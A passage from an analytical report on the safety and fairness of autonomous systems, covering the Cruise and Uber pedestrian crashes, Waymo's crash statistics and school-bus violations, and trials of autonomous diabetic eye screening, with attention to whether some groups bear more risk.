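According to Exponent's analysis, which Cruise commissioned, the Cruise software had correctly classified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it planned its own route without accounting for what might happen if they collided. The woman tumbled over the Nissan and landed in front of the Cruise car 0.78 seconds before it reached her. By then the software was tracking her only intermittently. The car began braking a quarter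 of a second before contact and hit her at 18.6 mph.

The car then had to classify the collision. The lidar it used for this detected only the woman's raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane. The software wrongly inferred that she had been beside the car and classified the frontal collision as a side impact. After a frontal impact with a pedestrian, the car should have made an emergency stop and stayed there. For this supposed side impact, the software selected a less drastic response, pulling over into the outermost lane.

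The car was already in that lane, but its digital map marked the edge of the lane incorrectly, so the software kept searching for somewhere to stop. After a halt of less than a tenth of a second, the car moved off with the woman underneath and reached 7.7 mph. Her feet and lower legs remained visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and didn't classify or track them. The car stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a mechanical fault.

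### What a human driver would have done

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided hitting the woman. To stop in time, the car had to start braking by the moment she landed in the lane, 0.78 seconds before contact. Drivers typically take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react, even when they expect a hazard.

Software can react faster than that. Exponent says the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had responded to the Nissan hitting the woman. This is hard to reconcile with its own figures, because the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, so the Cruise car had about two seconds in which it could have begun to brake. Stanford CIS (2024), a commentary from the university's Center for Internet and Society, notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its published analysis is heavily redacted.

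Exponent's other main conclusion was that an alert and attentive driver would have realised that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating. This conclusion is more persuasive because it went against Exponent's client. The lack of a driver therefore probably made little difference to the first impact but a large difference to the dragging.

A supervisor in the Cruise car might also have prevented much of the dragging, even without watching the road beforehand. The impact would have alerted them, whereas nothing alerted the Uber operator in Tempe until it was too late. After the impact, the Cruise car took almost nine seconds to reach its final stop. A supervisor with a foot near the brake would have had time to intervene, though they might have assumed that the car was pulling over for a good reason.

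Cruise had remote assistance staff in Arizona, who received the first report of any accident. According to notes from an internal interview, one of them saw the woman thrown onto the car and heard the bumps, while another saw that the car was already pulling over. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated the company's response, was unable to interview either of them. The car did not need staff approval to move, even if, as the notes suggest, some staff learned of the collision while it was happening.

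Real drivers aren't always alert and attentive. The Nissan's driver hit the woman without braking and then fled. Police judged that driver most at fault but also cited the woman for crossing against the signal.

### Bias by design assumption

Each investigation found that the system badly handled people in a particular situation, whoever they were. Neither found demographic bias, but neither set out to compare how the software treated people of different ages, sexes or skin tones.

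In Tempe, the pedestrian was crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this. It used motorised dummies to train its operators to look out for such pedestrians, and operators told the NTSB that they met them routinely. But the software could not assign them the goal of crossing the road. The woman broke Arizona law by crossing there, and the NTSB thought drug use might have impaired her judgment. Arizona law also requires drivers to take care to avoid any pedestrian on the road, including one who should not be there.

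Uber's software was less prepared for pedestrians outside crosswalks, which counts as algorithmic bias if the groups are people who use crosswalks and people who don't. In principle, human supervision reduced that bias, because Uber had trained its operators to handle the pedestrians its software was least prepared for, although an operator who was watching television protected neither group. Removing operators who caught those errors especially often would have increased both the gap and the ratio between the two groups.

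Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) describes the fault in the San Francisco crash as affecting people lying on the ground in front of the car, and mentions no demographic group.

Assumptions like these could still harm some demographic groups more than others. People who live where crosswalks are far apart have more reason to cross between them. In Tempe, the nearest crosswalks to the crash site were about 115 metres away in one direction and 820 metres in the other. Frail people may be more likely to fall in the road. But showing a demographic difference would require data on many encounters, and each investigation examined one crash.

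### One fault in every car

Uber's other cars of the same Volvo model ran the same system as the car in Tempe. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changed, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake without the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version classified the woman correctly at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber could install these changes on every car, but to improve its operators, it had to give each one at least 30 more hours of training and continue monitoring them.

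Cruise's recall shows the same uniformity on a larger scale. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that all 950 copies of the driving software it covers had the defect. The affected versions dated back to October 2021, so Cruise cars had probably been driving with the fault for up to two years before one dragged a pedestrian. The company estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 50,000 miles a year, that would mean between one such collision every two years and about five a year.

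The remedy was a single update to Cruise's collision-detection software. Cruise said that with the update, the car would have stayed still on 2 October. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Cruise sent the update wirelessly to its supervised test cars. Cruise promised to install it on the driverless cars before they returned to service.

Cruise had already used this approach once that year, for software that could wrongly predict the movement of articulated vehicles. An earlier *Equipment Recall Report*, from April 2023, covers 300 units, and again all of them had the defect. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* on the fault, every affected vehicle had received an update by 25 March.

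The update in the October recall addressed only how Cruise's cars behave after a collision. NHTSA was also investigating how the cars behaved around pedestrians in the road, after two reports of crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

A fleet can keep using faulty software after someone finds the fault. The day after the crash, Cruise's engineering and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. According to the report Cruise commissioned, two senior executives decided that the data did not justify it, and the chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Cars with the same fault kept driving, with no one inside who could stop them, until California suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October and Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere two days later.

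Regulators can order a fix only if they know what happened. According to NHTSA, Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed its one-day and ten-day crash reports but left it out of both. Chapman (2024), in *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*, reported a $1.5 million penalty. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead, but Cruise later admitted to the US Department of Justice that it had submitted a false report.

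In Tempe, the operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the recorded data contradicted her account. In San Francisco, the car's cameras recorded it dragging the pedestrian, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency.

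## Waymo's record without a driver

The Tempe and San Francisco investigations each examined one crash, which can show how a system fails but not how often it fails or whom it hurts most. Measuring that requires a large fleet and a count of its miles. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has both, and reports on its safety page that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

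### The company's figures

Over that distance, Waymo's cars had about 180 crashes in which someone was hurt, including crashes that other people caused. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had about 1,020, so its rate was 82% lower. Its cars had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with an estimated 58 for human drivers, and 7 injury crashes involving pedestrians, compared with an estimated 93.

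The expected numbers come from a benchmark that Waymo builds in three steps. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates, leaving out freeways. It then assumes that 100 injury crashes took place for every 68 on record, because a federal study estimated that 32% of injury crashes never reach police records. Finally, it gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.

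The weighting matters because dense districts have more crashes per mile. Suppose human drivers in a city have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is 3. If robotaxis do three-quarters of their driving downtown, they should be compared with a human rate of 5, which is what human drivers would average if they split their miles the same way.

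Waymo also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two human drivers collide, both cars count towards the human rate, but when a Waymo car collides with a human driver, only the Waymo car counts towards Waymo's rate. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting each human crash once would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

Some differences between Waymo's data and the human benchmark remain. The human mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for the time of day. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, but a robotaxi often replaces a taxi or ride-hailing driver, and Waymo knows of no suitable public data on those drivers. To match police records, Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. If another driver swerved around a stopped Waymo car and hit a pedestrian, the crash would not appear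 in Waymo's total.

Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. New safety equipment therefore explains little of the difference.

### The Insurance Institute's study

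The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US nonprofit known for its crash tests, made a comparison using a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA about crashes between July 2021 and December 2024. Merging duplicates left 977 incidents. They then removed incidents that happened off public roads or with the automation switched off, and those that weren't real crashes, such as when a parking barrier touched the car. They also removed two that lacked a usable description, which left 736.

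Waymo had added unreported crashes to the human total, whereas Teoh and colleagues removed minor crashes from the robotaxi total. They read each incident's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They kept 159 of the 736 incidents, including borderline cases. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles.

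Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Its rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

| City | Waymo's figures: injury crashes per million miles (Waymo, human) | Difference | Institute's figures: police-reportable crashes per million miles (Waymo, human) | Difference |
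|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56, 1.95 | 71% fewer | 1.10, 4.63 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 0.67, 6.71 | 90% fewer | 1.56, 2.40 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 0.86, 2.49 | 65% fewer | 1.16, 4.01 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 0.52, 3.25 | 84% fewer | 3.60, 3.48 | 3% more |
| Atlanta | 0.81, 6.44 | 87% fewer | Not covered | |
| All | 0.67, 3.77 | 82% fewer | 1.28, 4.06 | 68% fewer |

The Institute's result for Austin is based on 2 crashes in 555,000 miles. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate there could have been from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles, so we can learn almost nothing from the comparison. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in the city, and its injury figures there are similar to those elsewhere.

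The disagreement over San Francisco matters more. The two comparisons count different crashes over different periods, but much of the disagreement comes from the human benchmark. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes in the San Francisco area at 1.27 per million miles. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise that to about 1.9, still far below Waymo's benchmark of 6.71. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the same correction makes the Institute's rates almost identical to Waymo's benchmarks.

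Geography is the most likely explanation. The Institute's area includes Oakland and other places around the bay, while Waymo gives more weight to the crowded streets where its cars drive. Waymo's choice is closer to a like-for-like comparison, but it strongly affects the overall result because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes Waymo would expect from human drivers. If we use the Institute's corrected rate for San Francisco and keep Waymo's benchmarks elsewhere, the overall reduction falls from 82% to about 71%, which is still large.

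The Institute's study has limits. The researchers made a subjective judgment about which crashes a reasonable person would report. Their decisions look sensible, since the federal reports mention police involvement in 68% of the crashes they judged reportable and 16% of those they rejected. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the driverless crashes, 31 had nobody inside, which lowers the injury rate because fewer people could be hurt. The study also relies on mileage figures from Waymo and on crash descriptions that the companies wrote and partly redacted. Two of the study's researchers had previously written a checklist of research methods with Waymo researchers.

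Even this comparison isn't possible for other companies, because Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable crashes of driverless Cruise cars but could not calculate a crash rate.

Neither comparison covers freeways. On 17 November 2026, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on them after what the company called encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). By the end of the month, Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, partly because some had entered closed freeway lanes (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Few pedestrians walk along freeways, but road crews work in closed lanes, and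 the published crash rates don't measure the risk to them.

### What the totals can show about groups

Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than its benchmark, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. The smallest improvement is in rear-end crashes, with 88 injury crashes against 169 expected, or 48% fewer. In the Institute's data, the Waymo car was usually the one in front.

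The Institute's own data include too few collisions with people outside cars to confirm this. Teoh and colleagues found one police-reportable collision between a driverless Waymo car and a pedestrian. That rate is 76% below that of human drivers, but the confidence interval runs from 97% below to 69% above. They also found three collisions with cyclists, a rate 19% above that of human drivers, with an even wider interval.

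Comparing demographic groups is even harder because the published data don't include skin tone and include little about age. Waymo's release notes describe a file that lists crashes with their "group membership" (Waymo (2025)), but the file groups crashes by outcome, such as an injury or a deployed airbag, not by who was hurt.

The low total still limits how badly any sizeable group can have fared. Suppose a group would have suffered 20% of the pedestrian injury crashes under human drivers, which is 18.6 of the 93. Even if all 7 of Waymo's crashes had injured members of that group, it would have had 62% fewer crashes than with human drivers. But a group whose expected share is below about 7.5%, or 7 of the 93, could be worse off with Waymo's cars than with human drivers without this showing in the totals.

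Chance also affects the count. If crashes happen independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and a count of 7 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.8 to 14.4 for the long-run average over the same distance. The last column of the table shows the worst case again, using 14.4.

| Group's share of expected crashes | Expected with human drivers | If all 7 crashes struck the group | If the true average is 14.4 and all struck the group |
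|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.5 | 85% fewer | 69% fewer |
| 20% | 18.6 | 62% fewer | 23% fewer |
| 10% | 9.3 | 25% fewer | 55% more |
| 5% | 4.7 | 51% more | 3.1 times as many |
| 2% | 1.9 | 3.8 times as many | 7.7 times as many |

With the higher figure, the data can rule out that a group is worse off only if the group's expected share is at least 15.5%. Women and older people probably exceed that share, but children may not, and wheelchair users almost certainly do not.

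The calculation assumes that each crash injures one pedestrian, that injuries are equally severe with and without a driver, and, most importantly, that 93 is the right benchmark. In the Institute's data, human drivers in the four areas had 0.084 police-reported pedestrian crashes per million miles. That rate, corrected for unreported crashes and applied to Waymo's mileage, gives about 34 expected crashes instead of 93. The 7 actual crashes would still be 79% fewer, but a group would need an expected share of about 21% to be sure of having benefited. The right benchmark is probably much nearer to 93, because Waymo drives so much in districts where many people walk.

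A group can also become safer while its risk rises relative to other groups. Suppose human drivers injure two groups at the same rate, and the smaller one accounts for 20% of expected crashes. If 3 of Waymo's 7 crashes struck the smaller group and 4 the larger, injuries would have fallen by 84% in the smaller group and 95% in the larger. Members of the smaller group would now be three times as likely to be hit as members of the larger. But even if the cars treated everyone identically, at least 3 of the 7 crashes would strike the smaller group about 15% of the time by chance.

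The crash record therefore can't show whether Waymo's cars also miss more children than adults, as the research detectors did. If Waymo's improvement were the same for every group, a group with a tenth of the expected crashes would be expected to have had 0.7 crashes so far. Waymo's cars would have to drive nearly 4 billion miles for that number to reach 10.

### Where the cars drive

Comparing neighbourhoods is more practical, because it needs only the location of each crash. Waymo publishes its mileage, human mileage and human crash counts for small squares of the map. It also gives the zip code of most of its own crashes, except for a period in 2025 when the federal reporting form left it out. Researchers could combine these files with census data to compare richer and poorer districts, although a pedestrian hit in one district may live in another.

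Such a study would also have to consider where the service operates, because cars that were equally safe for everyone could still widen a gap between neighbourhoods. Suppose robotaxis have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers everywhere, and replace 10% of the driving in one district but 1% in another. Injury crashes would fall by about 8% in the first district and less than 1% in the second. If the second district was already more dangerous, both the difference and the ratio between the two districts' injury crash rates would grow. Waymo says its mix of driving largely reflects where customers want to go, so where the cars drive depends partly on who can afford the rides.

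The benefit also depends on robotaxis replacing other cars. Teoh and colleagues warn that if robotaxis add traffic instead, the extra miles could reduce or reverse the gain for the population as a whole. The districts with the most robotaxis would then bear most of the added risk.

### From supervisors to remote staff

Waymo's early tests give a rare estimate of how many crashes a person in the car prevents. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Matthew Schwall and colleagues at Waymo reported on about 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix, nearly all with a trained operator at the wheel. When an operator took over, the researchers simulated what would have happened otherwise. They counted 47 collisions and minor contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated, which suggests that operators prevented 62% of them.

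These figures describe much older software, and a simulation relies on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted. They also include only an overall catch rate, so they don't show whether removing the operators would have affected children more than adults.

Today's driverless cars have remote assistance instead. In unusual situations, a Waymo car can send a question to an agent. Agents can also direct the car to a place such as the kerb and call the emergency services, but they cannot replace an operator who can stop the car at once.

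An agent can correct an error only if the car requests help, and a failure to detect a child would not trigger a request. A doctor who sees only the cases that a diagnostic program defers is limited in the same way.

Waymo's safety page does not give the number of agents per car. A company could manage with very few, because agents answer questions instead of watching each journey. If each of 4,000 cars sent one question an hour and each answer took 30 seconds, about 33 agents working without a break could handle them, or one for every 120 cars. Waymo says an independent audit found that its programme follows industry best practice. The trade publication School Bus Fleet reports that US senators have nevertheless investigated how companies use remote staff, after an agent gave a car in Austin the wrong answer.

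### Passing school buses in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus while it is showing its stop signals. The bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm while children get on or off, because some may have to cross the road.

In autumn 2025, Waymo cars began to stop for school buses and then drive on too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company traced the fault to an August software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. Because of the change, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move off to clear the path.

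On 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside a school bus, then drove around its front and down its other side, passing close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after seeing a media report. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and the agency considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025)).

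Waymo installed a fix on every affected vehicle between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first incident it knew of. In December it filed a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which had the defect. The filing listed 12 citations and no collisions. The injury figures exclude these incidents because nobody was hurt, but the incidents exposed one group, schoolchildren, to a risk that lawmakers specifically sought to prevent.

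The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours. Waymo refused because it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The safety researcher Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that the company could also have put safety drivers in the cars. That would have restored human supervision only where the software had a known weakness, and cost much less than supervising every journey.

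The violations continued. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading children. The car sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

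In this case the software stopped the car and sent the right question to a human agent. The agent, who was supposed to correct the software, caused the violation by answering incorrectly, and a software update would not necessarily prevent the same mistake. The NTSB's preliminary report does not explain why the agent answered as they did.

The five other drivers show how badly humans can drive. Whether schoolchildren are worse off with Waymo depends on how often its cars illegally pass a stopped school bus when they encounter one, compared with human drivers. Waymo's safety board looked at human rates before deciding on the recall, but the recall report does not include them.

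Two days later, another Waymo car passed a bus on a route for pupils with special needs, some of whom may take longer to cross a road or notice a moving car. The NTSB is also investigating a violation in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. The school district has documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta have recorded six more. In one of the district's 19, the car drove on while a pupil was crossing. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo reported the fix complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

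Waymo updated its whole fleet in under two weeks, but the update evidently did not fix every cause of the violations. Rivers reports that one of the November 2026 recalls concerned a related problem, in which cars stopped by police officers' hand signals set off again too soon, as they had with the buses.

### A child near a school

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, where it had just dropped off a passenger. She had got out of a car in a queue of traffic and run across the road from between two vehicles. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph before it braked. The speed limit there was 25 mph, and a 15 mph zone had ended about 12 metres before that point. The girl had minor injuries and was able to walk to the kerb. A remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to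 the side of the road, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

This crash was almost certainly one of the seven pedestrian injury crashes in Waymo's figures, so at least one of them involved a child. One case is far too few to show that Waymo's cars are worse at avoiding children, but it raises the question of whether the software takes extra care where children are likely to appear. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough, given that it was close to a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026)).

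Whether a driverless car is driving safely near a school depends on what it is compared with. On a dry road, a car that starts to brake 0.3 seconds after a child appears can stop from 17 mph in about 6.5 metres. A human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would need about 8 metres even at 10 mph. A driverless car that reacts quickly can therefore be safer than a cautious human driver without slowing down for the school. But if it also slowed to 10 mph, it could stop in less than 3 metres and would not hit a child who ran out 5 metres ahead.

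## Diabetic eye screening without a doctor's reading

Autonomous eye screening could reduce inequality even if the software makes more mistakes than a doctor, because many of the patients it examines would otherwise not be examined. A driverless taxi, by contrast, usually replaces a car that a person would have driven.

### The disease and the photograph

In a photograph of the retina, the early signs of diabetic retinopathy are microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessel walls), small haemorrhages and exudates (fatty deposits from leaking vessels). In the most advanced form, proliferative retinopathy, fragile new vessels grow and can bleed. Fluid can also collect in the macula, the centre of the retina, and make it swell. An ordinary photograph shows this swelling poorly because it is flat.

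Huang, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity*, report that diabetic eye disease affects a third of people with diabetes and often causes no symptoms at first. US guidelines therefore recommend an eye examination every year. About half of patients do not see their eye doctor that often, according to an FDA official quoted in Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*.

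### From photograph to result

The FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, in April 2018. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine. The trade magazine Retinal Physician reports that the FDA has since cleared two more retinal systems, EyeArt and AEYE-DS.

A clinic staff member takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic nerve and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. A first program checks within seconds whether the photographs cover the right area and have adequate focus, colour and exposure. If they fail, the staff member tries again, up to three times, then widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and tries up to three more times. If these attempts also fail, the patient needs to see an eye-care provider.

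A second program makes the diagnosis, using a separate detector for each type of lesion, such as haemorrhages or exudates. Most of the detectors are neural networks trained on more than a million small patches of retinal images. Another algorithm combines the detectors' outputs into a single result for the patient. The system refers patients only if it detects more than mild retinopathy, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018).

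### The pivotal trial

The FDA based its decision partly on a 2017 trial at ten US primary care sites, described in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy. The staff who operated the system had four hours of training and no earlier experience photographing eyes.

Expert photographers then took three-dimensional photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina as the software's photographs, and a scan that measured the retina's thickness. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs without seeing the software's results. This was a demanding standard, because the readers could see disease outside the software's photographs.

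Of the 819 participants with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software identified 173 of them. Its estimated sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. It identified all 16 participants with proliferative retinopathy. Besides the two studies in which ophthalmologists' sensitivity was 33% and 34%, Abràmoff and colleagues cite a third in which it was 73%.

The researchers found that sex, race and ethnicity had no significant effect on sensitivity or specificity. This is weaker evidence of equal performance than it sounds, because they did not publish the rates for each group and the groups were small. If disease was as common among the 231 Black participants as in the whole sample, about 55 of them had it. With so few cases, the trial had only about an even chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference in sensitivity between Black participants and everyone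 else.

One statistically significant difference between groups was that the software raised more false alarms among people under 65. This is probably because younger retinas have a shiny inner surface that the software can mistake for exudates.

The trial also lost more participants from some groups than others. The accuracy figures leave out 73 of the 892 people who completed the trial.

| Participants | Left out of the accuracy figures |
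|---|---|
| Black | 34 of 265 (12.8%) |
| White | 34 of 557 (6.1%) |
| Aged 65 or over | 35 of 288 (12.2%) |
| Under 65 | 38 of 604 (6.3%) |
| Lens clouded or impossible to grade | 35 of 120 (29.2%) |
| Lens clear or artificial | 38 of 772 (4.9%) |

Abràmoff and colleagues report that the two sets of participants did not differ significantly by race. But a simple comparison of Black participants with everyone else shows a difference that chance alone would produce in well under 1% of trials.

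The software may not have been responsible, because it rejected the photographs of only 33 of the 73. The other 40 had no complete grading from the Wisconsin readers. The article does not give the race of the 33.

Rejecting a poor photograph is safer than guessing, and 10 of those 33 people did have the disease. But each of them would need a second appointment elsewhere. If the software rejects one group's photographs more often, that group benefits less from screening in the clinic, even if error rates among graded patients are equal.

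### Steps against bias and liability for errors

The developers guarded against racial bias mainly by building the system to detect lesions. A haemorrhage is a sign of retinopathy in a patient of any race, so a program that detects haemorrhages has less opportunity to learn a shortcut than one that learns directly from whole photographs. But the false alarms in younger people show that a detector designed to find the right lesions can still make more mistakes in one group because healthy eyes in that group look different.

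Retinal pigment could cause a similar problem because it varies with ancestry and changes the background against which a lesion appears. The developers also tested the system on a mixed population in ordinary clinics, and an outside firm locked the software during the trial so that the company could not adjust it.

The maker also accepts liability by contract in place of the clinician, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. This gives the company a financial reason to reduce errors, but it does less for equality. Patients can claim compensation only after discovering an error, and those who rarely see a doctor may discover it late or never.

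### Who ran the studies

Most of the favourable evidence on this system comes from researchers with ties to its maker, Digital Diagnostics. Michael Abràmoff founded the company and is its executive chairman, according to its announcement *Nature Study* (2024). He was the first author of the pivotal trial and of a later trial with a handheld camera, both of which the company funded. He also co-authored two studies of access, one of adults at Johns Hopkins Medicine and one of young people with diabetes.

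Outside firms managed both accuracy trials and kept the results from the company until the data were final, which makes manipulation unlikely. The researchers' ties to the company could still have influenced which questions they asked and which comparisons they emphasised.

### Clinics that adopted the system

Johns Hopkins Medicine, a US health system with more than 30 primary care sites, began installing the software in some of them in 2020. Huang and colleagues compared the share of patients with diabetes who had an eye examination in 2019 and in 2021, counting both software examinations and visits to an ophthalmologist. Each year included about 17,600 patients.

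At clinics that adopted the system, the share rose from 46.1% to 54.5%. At the other clinics, which referred patients to eye doctors, it stayed at about 40%. After adjusting for differences in their patients, the researchers estimated that the adopting clinics gained 7.6 percentage points more than the others.

| Patients at adopting clinics | Examined in 2019 | Examined in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 45.5% | 57.4% |
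| White | 45.7% | 51.0% |
| Asian | 61.1% | 60.9% |
| Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) | 30.2% | 43.8% |
| Military insurance | 63.1% | 64.9% |
| Living in the most deprived areas | 45.3% | 54.9% |
| Living in the least deprived areas | 53.7% | 53.7% |
| Preferring English | 46.1% | 54.7% |
| Preferring another language | 45.5% | 47.7% |

The strongest evidence that inequality fell concerns income. The gap in examination rates between patients with military insurance and those on Medicaid shrank from 32.9 points to 21.1, and the gap between the least and most deprived areas disappeared. Rates for Medicaid patients fell at the clinics that did not adopt the system, so a general improvement in their care can't explain the gain.

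The results for race are mixed. The researchers emphasise that the gap in examination rates between Asian and Black patients fell from 15.6 points to 3.5. But Black and white patients at these clinics had started with level rates, and by 2021 the rate for white patients was 6.4 points lower than for Black patients.

The gap between patients who preferred English and those who preferred another language also grew, from 0.6 points to 7. Only 112 patients were in the second group in 2019, so the change could be due to chance. It could also mean that a quick test offered during another appointment works less well when staff can't easily explain it. Huang and colleagues suggest that distrust of medical AI may have discouraged some groups from being screened, but they did not test this.

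The health system did not choose the clinics at random, and the pandemic came between the two years. The study also counted only examinations, so it can't show how many more people with disease the clinics found or treated.

### A randomised trial in young people

The ACCESS trial, reported in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, avoided the problem of self-selected clinics by randomly assigning 164 patients aged 8 to 21 at a diabetes centre in Baltimore to two groups. About a third of the patients were Black, and nearly half were on Medicaid. One group had the software examination during their visit, while the other received a referral to an eye-care provider and an explanation of why the examination mattered.

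All 81 patients in the software group completed the examination, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group within six months. Because everyone in the software group completed it, no demographic group there had a lower completion rate than another. This matters because 22 of the 35 patients who had never had an eye examination were Black.

The software flagged 25 of the 81, and 16 of those (64%) then saw an eye-care provider. Those 16 are 20% of the 81, about the same as the 22% of the referral group who saw a provider, though the researchers compare the 22% with the 64%. The software's advantage was that it directed visits to people more likely to need them. None of the 18 patients examined in the referral group had the disease.

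A retina specialist re-read all the photographs the software had read as a precaution, because the FDA had not authorised the system for anyone under 22. Judged against the specialist's readings, the software missed no one with the disease, but its specificity was only 78.9%. These figures imply that about 10 of the 81 patients had the disease and that about 15 of the 25 referrals were false alarms.

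Flagged patients who did not see an eye-care provider were more likely to be Black and on Medicaid. The numbers were too small for the difference to be statistically significant, but the pattern suggests that inequality could reappear in follow-up care.

The Baltimore trial compared the software with referral, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from removing the human reader. A clinic can also save the patient the journey by taking the photographs itself and sending them to a specialist elsewhere. The software adds an immediate result. In a trial in Rwanda, 51.5% of patients who received an immediate result produced with AI attended their referral appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for human grading, according to *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*. This gain of about 12 points is a better estimate of the effect of speed alone than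 the 78-point difference in completed examinations in Baltimore.

### A cheaper camera that misses more

Clinics in poor and rural areas have been slow to adopt the autonomous system, partly because of its cost and the space it needs. In *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024) tested a version for a cheaper handheld camera that takes one photograph of each eye. These photographs have less contrast and cover less of the retina.

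The trial enrolled 626 people at eight US primary care sites. Among those with full results, 46% were Hispanic and 17% were Black. Sensitivity was 81.5% and specificity 82.2%, both lower than in the pivotal trial. The software missed 14 of 60 eyes with sight-threatening disease, mostly macular swelling. Experts at the Wisconsin centre who read the same handheld photographs missed all 14 and nine more, so adding a specialist reader would probably not have caught these cases, though a better camera might have.

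These results depend heavily on the standard used. The software detected 97.3% of diseased eyes when judged against the experts' reading of the same photographs, but 79.6% when judged against the fuller set of photographs and scans.

The researchers found no significant difference by sex, race or ethnicity, but again published only the results of the statistical tests, not the underlying rates. For sex, the p-values were 0.066 for sensitivity and 0.057 for specificity, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. There could still be a real difference between men and women, and without the rates a reader can't tell which sex would be worse off.

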